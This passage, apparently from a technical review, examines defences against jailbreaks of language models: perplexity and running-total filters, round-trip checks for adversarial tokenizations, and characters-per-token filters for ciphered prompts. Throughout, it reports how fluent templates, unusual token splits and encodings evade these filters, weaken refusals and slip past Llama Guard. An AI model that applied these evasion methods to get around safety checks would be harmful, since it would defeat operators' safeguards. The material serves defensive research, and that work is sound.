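*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses a running total, a method from industrial quality control. The detector adds each token's score minus a baseline to the total, and resets the total to zero if it would go negative. With a baseline of 5 bits, ordinary 4-bit tokens keep the total at zero. The surname raises it to 10, and the next ten ordinary tokens bring it back to zero. The suffix raises it to 140. The suffix starts roughly where the total was last zero before the alarm.

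Their main version scores each token by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is the average surprisal the model expects, instead of the surprisal of the actual token. It takes its baseline from the system prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the running total reached an AUROC of 0.88 with entropy and 0.92 with surprisal. The highest surprisal of any single token reached only 0.78, so how the token scores were combined mattered more than which score was used. Among prompts flagged by the entropy version, 80% were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for window filters.

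### Results from 2025 and 2026

Unreadable suffixes remain easy to detect. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter with a ten-token sliding window on attacks against 13 models. A version of Llama 3 8B computed the perplexities, and the threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against two of the models, before and after filtering.

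| Attack | Vicuna 13B, before | Vicuna 13B, after | Qwen 7B, before | Qwen 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 34.0 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| GCG suffix | 89.9 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Long template plus suffix (SAA) | 84.9 | 3.1 | 82.4 | 3.1 |
| Long fluent template (AutoDAN) | 89.3 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| Rewording by another model (TAP) | 70.0 | 14.5 | 69.8 | 20.1 |

GCG's success rate fell to zero on all 13 models. The AutoDAN prompts were at least 37 times as long as the original requests, and their fluent templates lowered the average perplexity of the whole prompt, but measuring perplexity in windows revealed short improbable passages. Almost all plain harmful requests still passed, because perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, not whether the request is harmful.

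The false positive rate in this test is uncertain because 0.5% of 600 is only three prompts. The threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and the rate on real traffic could be several times higher.

To make the task harder, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 attacks of five kinds, most of them designed to be fluent, and selected 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models, but this follows from the matching and doesn't show how the filter would do on ordinary traffic. More informatively, the best window still reached 0.77 to 0.91. The best window length was 1, 10 or 15 tokens depending on the model, and 20 tokens did worse. The running total matched or beat the best window's AUROC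 on five of the six models, but its advantage in F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally, disappeared when they set the threshold without examples of the kind of attack under test.

Google had a similar experience with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or email. Perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports no detections in 3,000 trials with fluent jailbreaks.

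### Choosing a scoring model, a threshold and a unit

The model that will answer the prompt has to process it anyway, so using its probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Operators who cannot access those probabilities need a separate scoring model. GPT-2 is small and free, but its training data was mostly English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for detecting machine-written text, performed worse on other languages with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data.

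NVIDIA includes two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety filters to chatbots. Both use GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*. The first check flags a prompt if its beginning or end has a perplexity above a threshold, which is 1,845.65 in the example configuration. The second divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79, so it would flag a prompt of length 3,000 with a perplexity of 30, which scores 100. This second check can catch long, fluent jailbreaks that a high-perplexity filter would miss, but it could also flag a long news article pasted into a chat.

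*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) argues that perplexities from large language models are hard to interpret and can't be compared between models. It instead uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one using counts from a text corpus. An operator can look up which pair of tokens caused an alarm, and the same filter can protect any model. The filter uses windows of eight tokens and a threshold of 38,276, which lets 99.9% of natural text through. This threshold is much higher than those for GPT-2 because a bigram model has so little context that it predicts even normal text poorly.

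Most filters average over tokens, but they could average over bytes instead. In the dilution example, if every token has four bytes, the ordinary text has 1 bit per byte and the suffix has 3. If the suffix consists of two-byte tokens, it has 6 bits per byte, although its perplexity is still 4,096. Averaging over bytes could also help detect encoded text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from normal ones. If encoding a prompt doubles its number of tokens but leaves its perplexity and number of bytes unchanged, its bits per byte double.

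Scores in bits per byte are also easier to compare across tokenizers, but the comparison is imperfect, so an operator who changes the scoring model should still set the threshold again.

### How many flags are real attacks

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than these detection rates suggest. The table uses the earlier example of a million prompts with 1,000 attacks. The first row shows the hypothetical filter from that example. The other two rows use published false positive rates and assume the filter catches every attack.

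| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| Ten-token chunks (Jain and colleagues) | 100% | 8.9% | 88,911 | 1.1% |
| Ten-token sliding window (Mura and colleagues) | 100% | 0.5% | 4,995 | 17% |

If a detector catches 90% of attacks, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the prompts it flags to be real attacks. At that rate, only about nine in 10,000 harmless prompts would score above the threshold, so an operator would need a large sample of real traffic to set the threshold reliably.

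Because a perplexity filter raises so many false alarms, it is more useful for choosing which prompts to check further than for refusing prompts outright. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their running total to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, the first stage avoided 42% of the calls to the original version of Llama Guard. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard alone.

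### What string probability would change

Replacing the canonical path's probability with the string probability would lower every whole-prompt surprisal by the gap between the two. In the measurements by Cao and Rimell and by Chirkova and colleagues, this gap averaged at most about 2% of the bits. If both parts of the prompt in the dilution example lost 2%, the ordinary text would fall from 4 to 3.92 bits per token and the suffix from 12 to 11.76, still three times as many.

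The gap inside adversarial suffixes is unknown, but it would have to be very large for a suffix to pass a filter. Suppose the filter has a perplexity threshold of 1,000, or 9.97 bits per token. A suffix at 12 bits per token would pass only if its surprisal fell by 17%. If it fell by 10%, five times the largest average in those measurements, the suffix's window would still have a perplexity of 1,783.

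The correction also does little for the most common false alarms. Code, formulas and languages with little training data score high because the text itself is improbable under the model, not because the tokenizer splits it badly. For example, the gap for Basque under the multilingual model BLOOM was 1.3%. A harmless Basque prompt would fall only from 11 bits per token to 10.86, and the filter would still flag it.

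String probability could help more with short prompts and windows, where a single word has a large effect on the average. If "This film is goodd" has five tokens, a gap of 0.32 bits would bring its perplexity below 1,000. This is plausible, since Chirkova and colleagues found larger gaps for two phrases with made-up words. In a ten-token window, a word like "Hypnopaturist", whose gap is 11.3 bits, would lower the average by 1.13 bits per token. That would reduce a perplexity of 1,500 to 685 and clear a harmless prompt. But adversarial suffixes often contain misspelled and run-together words, which may also have large gaps, so the same correction could clear some attacks.

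Summing over all tokenizations can only lower a score. (For a window, this holds if the operator keeps the tokenization of the preceding text fixed.) Any improvement therefore has to come from clearing false alarms, which might allow a lower threshold. In the invented example with a million prompts, even if the correction cleared half of the 9,990 false alarms and lost no attacks, only 15% of the remaining flags would be real attacks.

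None of these studies tested a detector that uses string probability, so we don't know how many false alarms it would remove or how many attacks it would miss. The bigram filter of Boreiko and colleagues would be a good place to start because it needs little compute. The lattice recurrence computes the exact sum over tokenizations, and an eight-token window of 32 characters would take at most 8,192 multiplications if the longest token had 16 characters. The result might not carry over to a transformer, which may distribute probability over non-canonical tokenizations quite differently.

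## Can a detector catch an unchanged text that has been split differently?

An adversarial tokenization leaves the request in plain English and changes only the boundaries between its tokens, so there is no strange text for a perplexity filter to detect. Anyone who can submit token IDs can send such an input, and an operator can detect it with a round-trip check, without running the model. Probabilities are useful mainly for judging the inputs that fail this check, since some of them are harmless.

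### Why an unusual split can weaken refusals

Models process text surprisingly well even when it is split in an unfamiliar way. *Broken Tokens?* reports that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when the splits were random, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The models seem to process such text as if it were misspelled. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) gave three models a short multiple-choice quiz and found that accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved away from the canonical one.

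Refusals are more fragile. Geh and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a relevant, detailed one. The table gives mean scores on AdvBench for plain requests, the same requests with adversarial tokenizations, and two attacks that add text.

| Input | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical tokenization | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
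| Adversarial tokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG suffix | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN template | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |

Changing the split multiplied the score by 7 to 14 without changing any characters, although other attacks did better on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The figures are averages of graded scores, so 0.275 does not mean that 27.5% of the attacks succeeded.

A separate safety classifier also misses more harmful requests if it receives the same tokens. Llama Guard classified 3.3% of the AdvBench requests as safe with their canonical tokenizations and 16.2% with the adversarial ones. An operator can avoid this by sending the classifier the text instead of the tokens, so that the classifier's own tokenizer produces the canonical split.

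Geh and colleagues attribute the fragility to a difference in scale: pretraining covers so much text that the model learns what many word fragments mean, while the later safety training is much smaller and uses canonical inputs. Wolf and colleagues found supporting evidence in OLMo 2 7B. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. It recognized every harmful prompt in canonical form, 60% of them with random splits, and only 32% with adversarial splits of the same token count as the random ones. A similar classifier for the topic of the request did no worse on adversarial splits than on random ones. The attack therefore seems to suppress the signal that triggers a refusal while leaving the model's representation of the topic largely intact. When the researchers added the signal back, the model refused 79% of the attacks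 that had worked.

An attacker can also succeed with random splits. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens produced an unsafe reply from the same model in 23% of attempts, compared with 40% for carefully chosen splits and 0% for canonical ones.

Most of this evidence concerns English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell less in English and more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. The study didn't measure refusals, so it is unclear whether the attack is more dangerous in those languages. A model that misreads a harmful request may not refuse it, but it may also not give a useful answer.

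Unusual splits can also bring back knowledge that developers have tried to edit or delete. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of alternative tokenizations recovered the model's earlier answer.

### How far the scores move

String surprisal is the same for every split of a text, so it cannot reveal this attack. Path surprisal does rise, and published perplexities suggest by how much. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, trained a model with 50 million parameters on canonically tokenized web text. Its perplexity on new text rose from 29.8 with canonical tokens to 98.1 with one random split added for every ten tokens, and to 474.7 with five.

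For a text of 100 canonical tokens, these perplexities correspond to totals of about 490 bits for the canonical path, 728 bits with 10 splits and 1,334 bits with 50. The last two totals are slightly too high because they assume that every attempted split succeeds, and some tokens can't be split. Subtracting the canonical path's bits gives a lower bound on the average path surprisal of about 238 bits for 10 splits and 844 bits for 50, or roughly 20 bits per split.

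This is ten times the 2 bits per extra token in the invented 100-byte example, where fragmenting a text lowered its perplexity. In the model that Steger and colleagues measured, fragmentation raises perplexity, so even an ordinary perplexity filter would give a fragmented text a higher score. But to distinguish an odd split from an obscure subject, a detector would have to subtract the canonical path's bits.

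At 20 bits per split, a request with 21 extra tokens would have a path surprisal of about 420 bits. This estimate is rough, because larger models may assign odd splits higher probability, and none of these studies measured path surprisal on adversarial tokenizations.

### The round-trip check

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". If a request contains the tokens "peng" and "uin" instead, the server decodes them to "penguin", encodes the word again, and gets different tokens from the ones it received. As long as the server uses the same tokenizer and settings throughout, an input passes this check exactly when its split is canonical. The check needs no threshold or model call, and no probability score can decide more accurately whether a split is canonical.

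The server can also pass the re-encoded tokens to the model, which removes the attack instead of flagging it. The model then receives the canonical request and refuses it as often as usual. The operator won't know about the attempt unless the server also logs the mismatch. Accepting only text also removes the attack, but Geh and colleagues note that some customers need token-level access, such as for fine-tuning.

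Re-encoding can lose information if different tokens decode to the same text. In Gemma 2's vocabulary, two token IDs stand for the letter q, and re-encoding can return only one of them. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Many of these pairs may consist of fragments of multi-byte characters, which software displays as the same replacement symbol. A group of 787 such tokens would form 309,291 pairs. If so, comparing raw bytes instead of displayed text would resolve most of the conflicts.

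### Harmless inputs that fail

A failed check proves that the tokens differ from the tokenizer's output, not that someone is attacking the model. Even without an attack, the model's replies sometimes contain non-canonical splits. These replies fail the check if chat or agent software sends them back as token IDs, but not if it stores them as text.

Developers who train agents have good reason to keep the token IDs. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes how decoding and re-encoding a reply can change its tokens, so training no longer uses the tokens the model produced. vLLM can therefore return the exact IDs of both prompts and replies. NVIDIA's *OpenAI compatible HTTP server on policy correction* describes the same mismatch between successive model calls, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends never re-encoding tokens after decoding them. A server that follows this rule and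 rejects all non-canonical input would sometimes reject its own output. It could avoid this by recording the IDs it generated and checking only the rest of the conversation.

A check can raise false alarms where separately encoded pieces of text meet. Suppose the server encodes the system prompt and the user's message separately, then joins the two lists of tokens. In the toy vocabulary, a prompt that ends in "ca" and a message that begins with "b" produce the tokens ca and b, but the tokenizer would encode the joined text "cab" as one token. Each piece is canonical on its own, but a check of the whole conversation fails. To prevent this, the check has to encode the same pieces separately and join them as the server does.

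Cutting a prompt to fit a length limit can have a similar effect. For example, if an OLMo 2 prompt has two spaces before a zero and the cut removes the zero, the two spaces should now be a single token, so the shortened prompt fails the check.

Other failures come from the sender's software or from a deliberate choice. Ghosh and Jyothi note that developers sometimes prune or replace a model's vocabulary after training, which changes how the tokenizer splits text. A program that still follows the old rules may send splits that the new tokenizer would not produce. Some users may choose an unusual split because it helps the model. According to *Broken Tokens?*, splitting text into characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%.

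Operators who want to allow such inputs can use path surprisal to sort the ones that fail the round-trip check. Only those failures need the two model passes, so the added computation is small. A model seldom generates a split to which it assigns very low probability, so the stray splits in its own replies should add few bits. For example, the non-canonical split of "tongueless" has a path surprisal of 0.95 bits. A heavily fragmented request would probably add hundreds. A threshold between these values would let most stray splits through and block the fragmented request.

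A low path surprisal doesn't guarantee that a split is harmless. Wolf and colleagues measured how splitting one token changes a model's predictions of the words that follow. The median split raised the surprisal of those words by only 0.16 bits, and 39% of the splits lowered it. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence raised it by 5.8 bits. The effect therefore depends heavily on which token is split, and a few splits in the right places might be enough for an attack. A high score can also be a false alarm, since a document that someone deliberately splits into characters would probably exceed any useful threshold. If an operator doesn't need to preserve the sender's tokens, re-encoding everything is simpler and safer.

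### Token sequences that no text can produce

On a service that accepts only text, the same check shows whether an attack could reach the model. Programs such as GCG search for attacks by changing token IDs, and many of the sequences they try are unreachable, meaning that no text would make the tokenizer produce them. For example, a GPT-2 attack might contain the tokens "tha", "n" and "ks". If someone submitted this attack as text, the tokenizer would produce the single token "thanks" instead, and the attack might no longer work.

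Attack programs usually filter out unreachable suffixes, but earlier tools checked only the suffix. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well models resist attacks, re-encodes the entire conversation, which also catches tokens that merge where the suffix meets the request or the chat template. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, it caught 2% more unreachable sequences than existing filters. The problem affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters were unreachable.

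Better filtering, together with other corrections to tokenization, led to attack success rates up to 28% higher on some models, so careless tokenization can make a model seem safer than it is.

Unreachable attacks can also make a detector look better than it is. If researchers store their test attacks as token IDs, a path-surprisal detector may catch many of them because of splits that a text-only service would never receive. For a realistic result on such a service, the researchers would have to decode and re-encode every attack and confirm that it still works before measuring the detector.

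### Training models to ignore the split

A server-side check cannot protect an open-weight model, because users can run the model on their own computers and feed it any tokens. Developers can instead train the model to behave the same way however the prompt is split. In Wolf and colleagues' consistency training, a frozen copy of the model receives a prompt in its canonical tokenization, while the model being trained receives random splits of it. The training penalizes differences between the two models, either in their next-token probabilities along a reply or in their internal activations at the end of the prompt. The reply always keeps its canonical tokenization.

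The table compares this with two simpler methods on OLMo 2 7B. The last three columns give accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). The first row shows percentages, and the others show changes in percentage points.

| Training | Successful attacks | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
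| Random splits in prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Random splits in prompts, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency of next-token probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency of internal activations | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Consistency training worked well only when it included harmful prompts and heavily fragmented splits. Attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time when the training used only harmless prompts, and 16.5% of the time when it used lighter splitting. The training also helped against an attack that changes the text itself. Eight random character substitutions in a harmful request raised the rate of unsafe replies from zero to 19.5% in the model without consistency training, while the rate stayed at or below 1% in the two models with it.

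The version that matches next-token probabilities raised the success rate of another attack, BEAST, which adds a suffix, from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo 2 and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma 3 4B. The version that matches internal activations lowered BEAST's success rate on all three models tested, but also cut Gemma's accuracy in mathematics by 54 percentage points. A developer who serves the model only through an interface that re-encodes every input would avoid these side effects.

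Steger and colleagues tested random splits on questions about letters and words. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on canonical text, answered 94% correctly, but only 6.1% on adversarially chosen splits. After fine-tuning on random splits drawn evenly from those with a given number of changes, it answered 69.6% correctly under attack. Showing a larger model five solved examples with random splits raised its accuracy under attack from 18.8% to about 50% without further training.

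Whether path surprisal remains useful after such training depends on which tokens the model learns to predict. If it learns to predict randomly split text, it spreads each string's probability over many tokenizations, as with BPE-dropout. Steger and colleagues pretrained a second copy of their 50-million-parameter model to predict randomly split text. The table compares the two copies and gives the extra bits for a text of 100 canonical tokens, calculated as before from the reported perplexities.

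| Splits added | Perplexity, canonical training | Extra bits, canonical training | Perplexity, random splits | Extra bits, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 0 | 53.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 98.1 | 238 | 43.9 | 27 |
| 50 | 474.7 | 844 | 30.3 | 165 |

Training on random splits reduced the penalty for a split from roughly 20 bits to about 3. Much of the remaining penalty may arise because the model spreads probability over many plausible splits, and that part is weak evidence of whether a particular split is suspicious. The second model's perplexity falls as the text becomes more fragmented, so a perplexity filter would rate the fragmented version as more normal than the original.

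Such a model also produces non-canonical text. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned on heavily split prompts and answers, between 42% and 92% of the tokens in the model's output were non-canonical. Even at 42%, if each token deviated independently, fewer than one in 200 ten-token replies would be entirely canonical. A round-trip check would flag nearly every reply returned as token IDs.

Splitting only the prompts avoids this problem. A split prompt has the same text as a canonical one, so it contains the same information about which reply is appropriate. Wolf and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable loss is therefore the same as in canonical training, and their models kept the share of non-canonical tokens below 0.1%. Because the loss covers only the reply, training never rewards a model for predicting an odd split inside a prompt. The path surprisal of such a prompt should therefore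 stay high, although Wolf and colleagues did not measure it.

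## Can garbled or encoded text be caught from the tokenizer alone?

A round-trip check detects only unusual splits. If someone enciphers a request and sends it as text, the server's tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization of the enciphered text, and the check passes. But the tokens are unusually short, which an operator can detect by counting characters and tokens, without running the model.

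### Why encoded text breaks into short tokens

Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens only from letter sequences that were frequent in its training corpus. With the merges from the earlier four-word dictionary, "lower" becomes two tokens, "low" and "er·". A Caesar cipher with a shift of three replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so "lower" becomes "orzhu". No merge applies to "orzhu", so it takes six tokens, one for each letter and one for the end mark. Reversing the word to "rewol" also gives six. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, turns "lower" into "10w3r", which takes five tokens because r still merges with the end mark.

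Real vocabularies contain many short letter combinations, so the effect is smaller but still large. In an example from Zychlinski and Kainan, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from the "I Have a Dream" speech into 128 tokens in English and 294 after a Caesar cipher. The cipher doesn't change the passage's length, so the average falls from 4.8 to 2.1 characters per token.

### Filtering by characters per token

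The ratio was first useful for cleaning training data. *SantaCoder* (2023) tested a filter that removed code files with few characters per token and found a modest effect on the resulting model. *GneissWeb* (2025) applied a similar filter to English web pages because some low-quality pages of similar length had very different token counts. The filter removes pages with unusually few or unusually many characters per token, and it raised a small model's average benchmark score by slightly less than one point.

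Zychlinski and Kainan use the ratio to detect jailbreaks. They collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: a Caesar cipher, reversed text, leetspeak, Base64 (which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols) and binary digits. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the original prompts from the encoded ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold, characters per token | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding | Implied false positive rate |
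|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The last column is an inference from the others. Four very different encodings have identical accuracy, which suggests that nearly all the errors come from the same normal prompts being flagged by mistake. If so, the false positive rate is twice the error rate, because half the prompts in each test are normal.

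The filter works on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can also search for an encoded passage inside a normal prompt. Suppose a prompt has 200 English tokens of five characters each and 50 encoded tokens of two characters each. The whole prompt averages 4.4 characters per token, well above any of the thresholds, but a window inside the encoded passage averages 2. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this on one mixed text with a sliding window of five tokens.

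They don't report how often windows flag normal text, and the rate could be much higher than for whole prompts. A 200-token prompt contains 196 five-token windows. If 0.1% of normal windows fell below the threshold independently of each other, 18% of such prompts would trigger an alarm. The overlap between neighboring windows would lower this figure, but an operator would still need a separate, stricter threshold for windows.

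### Normal text that also has short tokens

Zychlinski and Kainan measured accuracy on the same data they used to choose the thresholds. This probably matters little, since a single number fitted to 120,000 texts can hardly overfit. A bigger problem is that real traffic differs from the test data. Nearly 60% of the normal prompts came from two datasets, one about science and the other about the video game Dota 2. Five out of six texts in the test were encoded, while encoded attacks are presumably rare in practice. With 1,000 attacks in a million prompts, as in the earlier examples, and a false positive rate of 0.8%, only 11% of flagged prompts would be attacks, even if the filter caught every attack.

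Other languages also cause false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the ratio was much worse at separating encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. They therefore add GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits most characters in these scripts into fragments. When software decodes such a fragment on its own, it shows at least one replacement symbol, so the separately decoded tokens have more characters in total than the text. For example, the Chinese for "How are you?" has three characters but six GPT-2 tokens, which decode separately to at least six characters. For the English prompts and their encoded versions, the two character counts are equal. The operator can therefore identify text in these scripts and handle it separately. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

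Some languages are close to the thresholds even with a recent tokenizer. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) measured seven tokenizers on web text in 100 languages. Thai takes 0.37 tokens per character with Gemma 3's tokenizer, or about 2.7 characters per token, just under Gemma 3's threshold of 2.81. Czech and Polish, which use the Latin alphabet, take 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word, compared with 1.3 for English with OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer. If a Polish word averages seven characters, including the space, this is 1.9 to 3.2 characters per token. All the thresholds lie within that range, so whether the filter flags ordinary Polish depends on the tokenizer.

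Program code can also fall below the thresholds. NVIDIA documents a filter for code in training data that by default accepts files with at least 2.5 characters per token. A file with 2.6 would pass that filter, but the jailbreak filter would flag it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that perplexity can also be high for code, so it would not necessarily help.

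*GneissWeb* handles such differences with looser limits for pages on science, education, technology and health. A chatbot operator could also set thresholds by language and type of content, but would first have to identify both reliably in short prompts.

### Misspelled words

A typo also breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and the rare token "sembly". *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to errors such as "doctro" for "doctor", while tokenizers with smaller pieces split the two spellings more consistently.

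These splits are too mild for the filter that detects ciphers to catch. "Asssembly" still has 4.5 characters per token, far above every threshold. The effect on a whole prompt is smaller still. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character or swapped two neighboring ones in 10% of the words in mathematical word problems, and the average prompt grew only from 59 to 62 tokens.

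The damage to the answers was much larger. Swapped letters reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B on these problems from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding filler words such as "um" left it almost unchanged at 84.0%, even though fillers also make the prompt longer.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to find the corrupted words without access to the original text. They combined three signals in a majority vote:

- rarity: the word is unknown or very infrequent
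- surprisal: a small language model finds its tokens hard to predict
- fragmentation: the word has unusually many tokens for its length

The vote reached an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, and fragmentation alone reached 0.70 to 0.75. Most of the signal therefore comes from the tokenizer, and the language model and word list add a little.

This accuracy is still too low to raise an alarm for every flagged word. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.79 and ten words in a 100-word prompt are corrupted. The detector would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about two correct words. If it flagged correct words at the same rate in clean text, about 90% of clean 100-word prompts would have at least one flagged word. An operator would have to look for an unusual number or concentration of flags instead.

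Repairing the words was harder than finding them. Zhu and colleagues replaced each flagged word with the most frequent known word within two edits, which restored 67% of the corrupted words. A more cautious version restored 70%. Neither version significantly improved the models' accuracy on any of eight combinations of model and task, and accuracy became significantly worse on one. A wrong but fluent replacement can do more harm than a typo because it changes the meaning without leaving a visible error.

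Some of the most harmful errors leave no sign in the tokenization. When the corruption hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. A corrupted number is usually still a valid number, so it adds no extra tokens and can't be checked against a dictionary. String surprisal would also have difficulty catching these errors, because a problem about 41 apples is about as probable as one about 14.

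Fragmentation is also a poor measure of how much harm an error does. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, errors typical of scanned text, such as 0 for O, introduced new tokens equal in number to 15% of those in the original prompt, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Swapped letters introduced only about 5% but reduced accuracy to 79%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the resulting pieces are to the model. A string's probability might reflect this familiarity, which a token count can't measure.

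### Token length, perplexity and string surprisal

Zychlinski and Kainan computed perplexity with three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity clearly separated normal prompts from encoded ones only when they combined it with the number of characters per token.

Averaging per token can explain this. Suppose a model averages 4 bits per token on both versions of the 613-character passage, so both have a perplexity of 16. The English still totals only 512 bits, or 0.84 bits per character, while the cipher totals 1,176 bits, or 1.92 per character.

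However, string surprisal per byte may not rise for every encoding. An ideal model that recognized the Caesar cipher would predict the hidden English almost as well as before. Identifying which of the 25 shifts was used would add about 4.6 bits, and encountering a cipher at all would add perhaps 20. Its surprisal would then be only 0.88 bits per character. Real models do worse, but the better a model can read an encoding, the weaker this signal should become. The number of characters per token depends only on the tokenizer, so it would stay the same however well the model reads the encoding.

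Binary text is an even clearer exception. Each letter becomes eight digits and a space, so a model that has recognized only this pattern needs at most 8 bits for every nine characters, or 0.89 bits per byte. That is lower than the 0.94 bits per character that Chirkova and colleagues measured for ordinary news under GPT-2.

Probability-based scores should detect a typo in a short text better than token length does. In the earlier example, the typo changes "This film is good" to "This film is goodd". If the two versions have four and five tokens, their GPT-2 perplexities imply that surprisal along the canonical path rises from 1.7 to 2.8 bits per character, while average token length falls only from 4.3 to 3.6 characters.

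| Change to the text | Characters per token | Perplexity | String surprisal per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, reversed text, leetspeak, Base64 | Falls sharply (measured) | Overlaps with normal prompts (measured for all encodings together) | Should rise, but less if the model can read the encoding (not measured) |
| Binary digits | Falls sharply (measured) | As above | May stay normal or fall (not measured) |
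| Occasional misspellings | Falls slightly (measured) | Can rise sharply in short texts (measured) | Should usually rise (not measured) |

The expectations in the last column don't depend on summing over all tokenizations, and the canonical path's surprisal per byte should behave the same way. For the ciphered passage, including the other tokenizations would have to remove 664 of the 1,176 bits, or 56%, to lower its score to that of the English. On ordinary text, including them removes at most about 2% on average. Unless the reduction is enormous for ciphers, the sum would hardly change the result.

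A model's probabilities are more useful for judging prompts that the token count has already flagged. Suppose a Polish prompt has 2.5 characters per token, the same as some encoded text, but the model predicts it well, at 2.5 bits per token. That is 1 bit per character, low enough for the operator to clear the prompt after one pass through the model. Summing over all tokenizations might help with a few short, borderline inputs.

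Computing the exact lattice total under a tokenizer with fixed token scores, like the one Cao and Rimell used, would include all the paths and take less compute. Unlike a simple count, this total depends on how common each piece is, so it might distinguish a familiar fragment from a rare one such as "sembly". None of these studies tested it as a detector.

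## When does likelihood fail to separate normal from unusual text?

An exact P(x) would give the probability of a text under the model, but a detector is meant to tell whether the text came from the same kind of source as normal traffic. Low probability alone doesn't show that it came from a different kind of source, because any particular long text is improbable. GPT-2 averages 942 bits per 1,000 characters of news, so an ordinary story of that length has a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁴².

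### The likeliest sequence can be the strangest

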